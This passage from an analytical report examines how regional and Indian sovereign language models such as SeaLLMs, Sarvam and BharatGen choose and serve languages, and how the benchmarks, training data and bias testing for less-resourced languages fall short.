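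If developers choose languages by state status, they favour Lao over Javanese, although Javanese has many times more speakers. Choosing by number of speakers would favour Javanese and help other large peoples without a state language of their own, but it would leave out small nations such as Laos, whose citizens may have no other language in which to use a model. Neither rule covers Balinese or Batak. Speaker numbers also depend on how officials group languages, as when the Indian census counts Bhojpuri under Hindi.

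In July 2025, a year after its release, SeaLLMs 3 was still the newest regional text model on the project page, which also announced Babel and a speech model. It is unclear whether Alibaba is still developing the series in 2026. The company would still have influence in the region without it, because AI Singapore has built recent versions of SEA-LION on Alibaba's Qwen models.

### Local words and local knowledge

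Noor and Kanitroj doubt that training on a local language is enough to make a model local. They describe an Indonesian project in which community members wrote, translated and checked texts in Balinese, Buginese and Minangkabau. Balinese has a rich written tradition, so a shortage of text was not the main difficulty. But they argue that its historical writing has no equivalent of the Western category of fiction. Stories that an outsider would call myths are valid records, whose truth depends on how sacred their form and language are. A model that had first learned the Western distinction between fact and fiction could reproduce the words but wrongly treat these records as fiction.

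The example rests on a historian's 1990 article about Balinese texts, and it is easy to overgeneralize. Balinese people today also read newspapers and attend Indonesian schools, so a model that treated every chronicle as literal fact would misrepresent them in another way. Noor and Kanitroj did not test how any model handles such texts. Their smaller examples are easier to accept. *Kedaulatan*, the Malay word for sovereignty, comes from a term for a ruler's mystical authority, not control of a territory. And when collectors ask an indigenous community for text about greenhouse gases, the vocabulary may have to be invented, and outside ideas can then be mistaken for the community's own.

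Their second concern is the base model. All the Southeast Asian models released from 2020 to 2022 relied on American base models, but a quarter of those released in 2024 relied on Qwen. Some people suspect that Qwen reflects the Chinese government's sensitivities. Noor and Kanitroj treat this as a possibility, and add that Chinese training text could introduce similar biases into any model.

They also cite a study, partly by the SeaLLMs team, suggesting that multilingual models turn a question into English internally, work on it largely in English, and answer in the original language. The training method in SeaLLMs 3 comes from that study. If the study is right, training the 0.1 percent of parameters tied to a language may improve the wording of answers while leaving much of the reasoning unchanged.

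In late 2024 Noor and Kanitroj asked SeaLLM and ChatGPT, in English, Malay and Thai, how language and culture are related. Both models answered the Malay question in Indonesian. The two languages are close, but SeaLLM had been meant to support Malay from the start, so even a state language can be replaced by a larger related one. In Thai, SeaLLM mixed formal and informal words within a sentence and wrote some unclear sentences. ChatGPT gave more detail. Its reply to the Malay question mentioned Javanese, Minangkabau and dishes such as rendang, while SeaLLM's named no local language or custom.

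The comparison used one abstract question, with one published answer per model in each language, and the two researchers judged the answers themselves. They picked SeaLLM because it was the easiest regional model for a non-specialist to use. The comparison is good evidence of confusion between Malay and Indonesian, but weak evidence about anything else. It did not cover norms, law or minorities.

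### Who controls a language's data

In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Noor and Kanitroj argue that communities that speak neglected languages should be able to refuse inclusion, particularly if the main result would be a new market for imported products and ideas. Most plans to help these languages assume that their speakers want to be included. Data protection laws offer little help because they cover personal data, while a language belongs to a community. Noor and Kanitroj propose settling who owns the data, and who may decide about it, before anyone collects it. One option is a data trust, whose trustees exercise the community's rights over the data on its behalf. Another is a cooperative, whose members pool their data and set the terms for its use, including any payment. They point to Māori data sovereignty in New Zealand as a model, and ask whether some of the money meant to help these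 languages would do more good if it were spent on teaching them.

A community can most easily enforce a right to refuse for recordings and texts it has not yet published, because model builders can collect text from the web without asking. It is also unclear who may refuse on behalf of the whole community. Elders might want to protect sacred stories while younger speakers want a model that can help with homework, and a single yes or no would override one group. Control over particular texts seems more workable than a veto over a whole language.

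### The builders' case

Nguyen and colleagues have a good answer to the charge that they impose norms. Safety data in English often overlooks or conflicts with what people in Southeast Asia find sensitive, so a model without local data is no more neutral, because it keeps the norms of its American sources. William Tjhi of AI Singapore makes a similar case, as Nina Muslim (2024) reports for the Malaysian news agency Bernama. After reading a post from someone bothered by noise from a nearby mosque, Tjhi tested how several chatbots handled such a problem in Indonesian. Advice that ignores the place of the mosque in a Muslim-majority country could get a user into trouble. But the person asking may well belong to a religious minority, and a good answer has to serve that person too.

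Alibaba also gave native speakers a larger role over time. For SeaLLMs 3, they wrote seed questions and lists of topics, which gave them some say in what the model learned as well as how it phrased things. The company also published a base version, so others with the money and skill can post-train it to follow different norms. Noor and Kanitroj themselves see value in regional models, because people who have built one are better placed to make demands of foreign suppliers.

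This evidence doesn't show how the models treat minorities, and none of Alibaba's published scores separates out questions about religious, ethnic or political minorities. AI Singapore's newer safety test covers what is inappropriate in a local culture, but it also leaves open who within that culture decides. A more direct test would include questions in both Thai and Malay about schooling in Thailand's Malay-speaking south, and people from both Pattani and Bangkok would grade the answers. Builders would have to publish the two groups' grades separately, since an average would hide any disagreement.

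## India: Sarvam, BharatGen and the 22 scheduled languages

AI Singapore and Alibaba each drew up their own list of languages, while Indian developers can use the one in the constitution. The two main publicly backed projects, Sarvam and BharatGen, now both advertise support for all 22 scheduled languages, but ten or twelve of these get most of the training text and testing.

Both projects belong to the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about 1.2 billion dollars) over five years. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), the mission offers developers 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour. The mission received over 500 proposals to build models and chose twelve builders, including Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru, and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology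 Bombay. The support for Sarvam, in money and computing, is worth about 2.5 billion rupees.

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) notes that the mission's call for proposals favoured models trained on Indian data and aligned with India's languages and society. The review found that by August 2026 only Sarvam had published test results across several fields, while BharatGen had published a few results and the other ten developers little or nothing. Agarwal and Jain both work for the agency that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system, and the agency is a partner of Sarvam. Their review does not cover safety or alignment, so it cannot show whose values the models funded by the programme reflect.

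### A tokenizer for 22 languages, a budget for ten

In March 2026, Sarvam released Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, named for their billions of parameters. It trained both from scratch in India, on 16 trillion and 12 trillion tokens respectively, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Because it wasn't adapting a foreign base model, Sarvam could design its own tokenizer. The earlier Sarvam-M used Mistral's tokenizer, which handles Odia badly. The new tokenizer supports all 22 scheduled languages in 12 scripts, and Sarvam reports that it is much more efficient than other open tokenizers in Odia, Santali and Manipuri.

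The training text is less evenly spread across languages. Sarvam devoted "a substantial portion" of the training budget to the ten most spoken Indian languages, and its announcement gives no figure for any single language. A good tokenizer makes Santali cheaper to use, but the model's answers may still be poor if it was trained on little Santali text.

Sarvam's speech products have a similar gap. The Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) lists a speech recogniser for all 22 languages but synthetic voices for only 11, so speakers of the other 11 can dictate a question but can't hear a reply in their own language. The company's work for Aadhaar covers ten languages. Its other partners include the governments of Odisha and Tamil Nadu, so Odia and Tamil each have a paying customer with an interest in how well the models work, while Sindhi, a scheduled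 language that has no state, does not.

### What a 90 percent win rate measures

Sarvam reports that its larger model wins 90 percent of comparisons with rival models in Indian languages, and the smaller one 89 percent. The test began with 110 prompts in English: 50 for general chat and 20 each for science, mathematics and coding. Sarvam had them translated into the 22 scheduled languages, each in its own script and in the Latin letters that many Indians use for messages, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. It judged usefulness using English reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

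The test includes Latin script, which is a strength because formal tests usually leave out the way people type. But the average could hide a complete failure in a small language. A model that won every comparison in twenty languages and none in Santali and Manipuri would still average 91 percent. A win also shows only that an answer was better than the rival's, which may have been very poor. And the prompts were originally in English, so they don't show what a Bodo speaker would want to ask.

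It is also uncertain how well Gemini can judge the smallest languages, and the announcement mentions no check by native speakers. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA and AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, asked native speakers to review machine-translated test questions that an automatic judge had accepted. The reviewers rejected about 27 percent of them.

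Its October 2026 tests with NVIDIA also compare Sarvam's models with newer rivals. The table shows accuracy on Indian exam questions and usefulness scores from a chat test that rates the same four qualities as Sarvam's own chat test.

| Model | Indian exam questions | Usefulness in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B (October version) | 84.35 | 83.0 |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 87.63 | 77.6 |
| Sarvam 30B | 74.67 | 63.1 |
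| Google's Gemma 4 26B | 85.61 | 72.1 |

Sarvam's larger model gave more useful answers than either Gemma model, though its answers showed slightly less knowledge. Sarvam's smaller model did worse in both respects. Training for India can evidently help, but a general model from abroad may serve the large Indian languages just as well. The mathematics questions in this suite cover twelve Indian languages, so they don't measure performance in the other ten scheduled languages.

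### BharatGen's path from two languages to 22

According to the Department of Science and Technology's *Launch of BharatGen*, the project would focus on Indian languages with little digital presence and on methods that work with minimal data. When the government launched the BharatGen model in June 2025, it said the model supported 22 languages. But BharatGen's *Param2-17B-Thinking* (2026), a page in the government's model catalogue, describes the first text model, Param-1, as trained on only English and Hindi.

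BharatGen's next model, with 7 billion parameters, added 14 languages. It included Sanskrit but not Urdu, Santali, Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani or Manipuri. In the 2011 census, about 51 million Indians gave Urdu as their mother tongue and 24,821 gave Sanskrit. A shortage of text may explain why Bodo was left for later, but it is a poor explanation for Urdu, which NVIDIA and AI4Bharat class as high-resource. Most of India's Urdu speakers are Muslims, so the order in which developers add languages can affect a religious minority, even unintentionally.

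Param2, announced for a summit in Delhi in February 2026, finally covered all 22. It has 17 billion parameters and trained on about 22 trillion tokens in two phases. BharatGen's *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking* gives these amounts for the first phase:

| Type of data | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8.5 trillion | 60% |
| Hindi | 1.0 trillion | 7% |
| The other 21 Indian languages | 1.5 trillion | 11% |
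| Code, mathematics, technical text and instructions | 3.1 trillion | 22% |

Hindi had 14 times as much text as the average of the other 21 scheduled languages. This is roughly proportional to population, since Hindi made up 40 percent of the Indian-language text and the census counts 44 percent of Indians as Hindi speakers. However, that 44 percent includes speakers of Bhojpuri and other mother tongues that the census groups under Hindi, and the text may contain very little of those.

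BharatGen does not report how the 1.5 trillion tokens are divided by language, so Bodo's share is unknown. The test scores don't show how well Param2 handles Bodo either, because two of the Indian-language tests average ten large languages, including Bengali and Telugu, and two others use only Hindi. Param2 beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a general knowledge test in Hindi, by 59.23 to 50.29.

### Fifteen words for a Marathi speaker, a tenth of a word for a Santali speaker

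Developers have little text for training models on the smaller scheduled languages. *INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) counted the words for ten scheduled languages in FineWeb2, a large cleaned collection of web pages. The last column shows each language's word count divided by its number of speakers.

| Language | Words (millions) | Speakers (millions) | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
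| Nepali | 1,642.9 | 19.4 | 84.7 |
| Marathi | 1,541.2 | 99.1 | 15.6 |
| Odia | 333.8 | 42.6 | 7.8 |
| Maithili | 14.0 | 14.3 | 1.0 |
| Bodo | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Dogri | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Santali | 0.8 | 7.7 | 0.1 |

Marathi has about 150 times as much web text per speaker as Santali. Nepali and Maithili have similar numbers of speakers, and people speak both in India and Nepal, but Nepali is the state language of Nepal and has 85 times as much text per speaker. Being a scheduled language in India has not given Maithili nearly as much text as Nepali has gained from being a state language. The counts are rough because a program has to identify the language of each text and could mistake Maithili for Hindi.

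Maheshwari and colleagues also built IndicParam, a test of 13,207 multiple-choice questions from the 2012 to 2018 papers of a national examination for university teachers and doctoral students. The questions cover the ten scheduled languages and Rajasthani, and each is labelled as testing either language or factual knowledge. Indian examiners wrote them, so they avoid the problems of translation from English, but they still reflect the concerns of scholars rather than farmers.

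In late 2025 the best of 20 models, Google's Gemini 2.5, averaged 58 percent, compared with 45 for GPT-5 and 43.1 for DeepSeek's V3.2. No model scored above 53 percent in Bodo or Santali, and most scored below 36. Guessing among four answers would give about 25 percent. These models are now old, so their scores are not a reliable guide to current ones.

None of the 20 models tested on IndicParam was Indian. Some of the test's developers belong to BharatGen, but the scores BharatGen published for Param2 a few months later do not include it. Sarvam's release and the October 2026 suite also omit it. IndicParam is an obvious test of whether sovereign models serve the smaller scheduled languages, and the models' builders could run it in an afternoon.

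### Filling the gap with translated English

One way around the shortage is to generate the missing text by machine. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat translated English documents into all 22 scheduled languages and released the translations in October 2026. At 2.83 trillion tokens, the collection is the largest open one of its kind. The twelve languages they call high-resource account for 2.498 trillion tokens, or 88 percent, while the other ten, including Assamese and Santali, share the remaining 327 billion.

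Even those figures overstate how much text some of the ten languages have, because the tokenizer used for counting splits their scripts into small pieces. The amount of English text translated into each language is a fairer measure.

| Language | English source (billion tokens) | Translation (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 114.0 | 138.9 |
| Maithili | 20.0 | 31.3 |
| Santali | 8.3 | 40.8 |
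| Manipuri | 6.6 | 50.1 |

By token count, Manipuri has over a third as much text as Bengali. By content it has about a seventeenth.

The ten languages also got weaker quality control. For the first twelve, a model rewrote poor translations and checked them again. The other ten did not get this step, and NVIDIA and AI4Bharat have not yet established how well the automatic grades match native speakers' opinions. Only the first twelve have a version in Latin letters. In an experiment with Malayalam, training that included such text raised the score on mathematics questions typed in Latin letters from 30.1 to 73.1, although the two training mixtures also differed in other ways.

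When the team trained models on Punjabi and Malayalam separately, the first 10 billion tokens of translated text helped most. Punjabi mathematics scores rose from 66.7 to 78.2 with 10 billion tokens and only to 79.8 with 30 billion. Each of the ten smaller languages now has more than 10 billion tokens. If their scores improve as Punjabi's did, developers could close much of the gap with the text already available. Nobody has tested this for Bodo or Santali, where the translations are probably worse.

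Translated text also reflects the perspective of its source. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat acknowledge that it cannot supply facts missing from the English original. *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) objects that most models learn Indian languages from translations of English material collected mainly in cities, and so miss cultural differences. The paper gives the example of "I went to a movie yesterday with my friend", which reveals the speaker's sex in Hindi but not in English. A translation program has to pick one, and over billions of sentences the model learns the pattern in those choices.

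### Outside the schedule

Neither Sarvam nor BharatGen lists Rajasthani, Bhili, Gondi or Ho among its languages. The omission may matter least for Rajasthani, which has over 25 million speakers. Rajasthani and Sanskrit were the only languages in IndicParam in which any model scored above 54 percent, and models probably did well in Rajasthani because it is close to Hindi. Gondi is a Dravidian language and Ho is related to Santali, so a model's knowledge of Hindi helps little with either.

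The government has built a translator, Adi Vaani, for such languages. According to the Press Information Bureau's *22 Languages, Digitally Reimagined* (2025), it uses speech recognition and language processing to translate between tribal languages and major Indian ones in real time. It supports Santali, Bhili, Mundari and Gondi, several of which have been passed on mostly by word of mouth. The Ministry of Tribal Affairs works with Tribal Research Institutes and language experts on such tools. The government's description doesn't include Ho, which has over a million speakers, or any figures for accuracy or use.

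A translator is a sensible first tool because it needs less data than a language model and a Gondi speaker can use it right away, for example at a clinic. Combined with a Hindi chatbot, it could also answer questions by translating the Gondi question into Hindi and the Hindi answer back into Gondi. But if each translation preserved the meaning nine times out of ten, both would do so only 81 percent of the time. The answers would also reflect the Hindi model's information and norms. Gondi speakers would be using a model built by others, with no more influence over it than before.

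Some words have no translation. Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026), an article in the science magazine of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, describes a dish that Ho people in Jharkhand make from the yellow flowers of the amaltas tree, which they call *hari ba*. When a user asked an AI model for the recipe, it gave instructions for frying vegetables, as if the request were for *hari bhari subzi*. Chameli, a Ho speaker who coordinates community work for a local organisation, could not find a translation model that gave the Hindi for *gein*, a kind of mushroom that people forage there.

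Her larger worry is that Ho is "in danger of being erased by Hindi and Santhali", because young people find it easier to communicate digitally in those languages. Santali is among the worst-served languages on the Schedule, as the table above shows. But because it is on the Schedule, every list of the 22 languages includes it, and it also has a Unicode script and a place in Adi Vaani. Support for one minority language can therefore put pressure on a smaller neighbour. Her account is plausible, since being usable on a phone gives a language an advantage, but it is only one person's account, and nobody seems to have measured whether young Ho speakers are switching because of their phones.

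### The case for the schedule, and collecting by district

Builders have good reasons to start with the 22 scheduled languages. By the official count, they are the mother tongues of almost all Indians. The state produces examinations, laws and schoolbooks in many of them, which provide training text and test questions. A builder who began with Ho, an unscheduled language, would have almost no text, few trained annotators and no accepted test. Covering all 22 is also more than most researchers attempt. *BhashaSutra* (Kumar, Raj and Saha, 2026) surveyed over 200 datasets and found that most work concentrates on a few relatively well-resourced languages.

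These reasons favour starting with the 22 scheduled languages, but they don't justify leaving out all the others. They are also weak support for some of the Schedule's choices. A developer who follows it must support Sanskrit before Rajasthani, though Rajasthani has a thousand times as many native speakers.

Project Vaani, at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru, collects speech by district rather than by scheduled language. Its leader, Prasanta Ghosh, told Shaastra that workers gathered up to 2,000 pictures of local temples, bridges and rivers in each of 160 districts and asked residents to describe them. Participants don't need to read, and they talk as they normally would. Telugu in Visakhapatnam differs noticeably from Telugu in Anantapur, and a collection organised by language could easily miss that difference.

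Ghosh also wanted to avoid imposing labels. He notes that someone who speaks Angika may report speaking Maithili because Maithili has more prestige. A collector looking for Maithili would then mislabel the recording, and one looking for Angika might never find the speaker. Collecting by district means the speech is recorded whatever anyone calls the language.

The method has limits. Someone must eventually transcribe each recording, which is hard for a language without a settled spelling. Collectors can miss a small community within a district as easily as within a country unless they look for it. Recordings of people describing a bridge will improve speech recognition long before they support a model that can discuss land rights in Ho. Still, this seems the better way to find out what people speak, and the Schedule could then guide what to build first.

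### Whose traditions?

BharatGen's founding director, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, told Shaastra that India must control "the values embedded in post-training", and that its AI should reflect the country's own philosophical traditions and social realities. He argues that models trained mostly on Western text carry assumptions about reason, individual choice and social relationships. This is a real problem, but India's traditions also contradict one another. Some old Hindu legal texts rank people by caste, and B. R. Ambedkar publicly burned one of them. Ambedkar, the jurist who chaired the committee that drafted the constitution, was a Dalit, a member of the castes once treated as untouchable. A model cannot follow both Ambedkar and that text, so its builders have to choose between them.

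BharatGen's scores also suggest that building a model in India does not by itself give it better knowledge of Indian culture. On Sanskriti, an English-language test of that knowledge, Param2 scored 66.54 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 75.14. Param2 was ahead in Hindi, so its advantage is in language. A test of cultural facts would also not show which side a model's answers favour on caste.

Sarvam has described its method in more detail. It wrote a specification of how its models should behave, assembled safety examples that include risks specific to India, and added prompts designed to trick the model into harmful answers. It then trained the models on answers that fit its policy. The company calls the specification internal and says it drew inspiration from the published constitutions of leading models, the documents in which AI companies set out the values they train for. An Indian sovereign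 model therefore takes some of its approach to values from abroad. That is not a fault in itself, but the secrecy is a greater problem because Dalit and Muslim organisations cannot read the rules and object to them.

Researchers can look for unequal treatment from outside. According to Shaastra, Mohammed Safi Ur Rahman Khan and colleagues at AI4Bharat built Indic-Bias, a set of scenarios that touch on particular religious groups and communities, and used it to check whether models gave some groups better or more helpful answers than others. In a hypothetical test, a tester could ask how to respond to a landlord who refuses to rent out a flat, changing only whether the tenant is a Brahmin, a Dalit, a Muslim or a Santal. If the advice becomes shorter or more suspicious in tone for one of them, the model is biased.

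Sarvam and BharatGen published no Indic-Bias results with their models. The October 2026 suite has none either, although Khan contributed to it. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat list safety among the areas where significant gaps remain. The published results therefore do not show how the sovereign models treat people of different castes, religions and tribes.

Deciding what counts as bias is also difficult. Before testing its data for gender bias, Karya, a company that collects language data in Indian villages, held workshops to ask the communities where it worked what they considered biased. Participants completed sentences from their own lives, such as one about something a husband had said that his wife did not like. Karya's co-founder Manu Chopra wants to keep models from repeating such attitudes, for instance by assuming in translation that a doctor must be a man. The same method could work for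 caste or tribe, provided the workshops also included people who would not speak freely in front of their neighbours.
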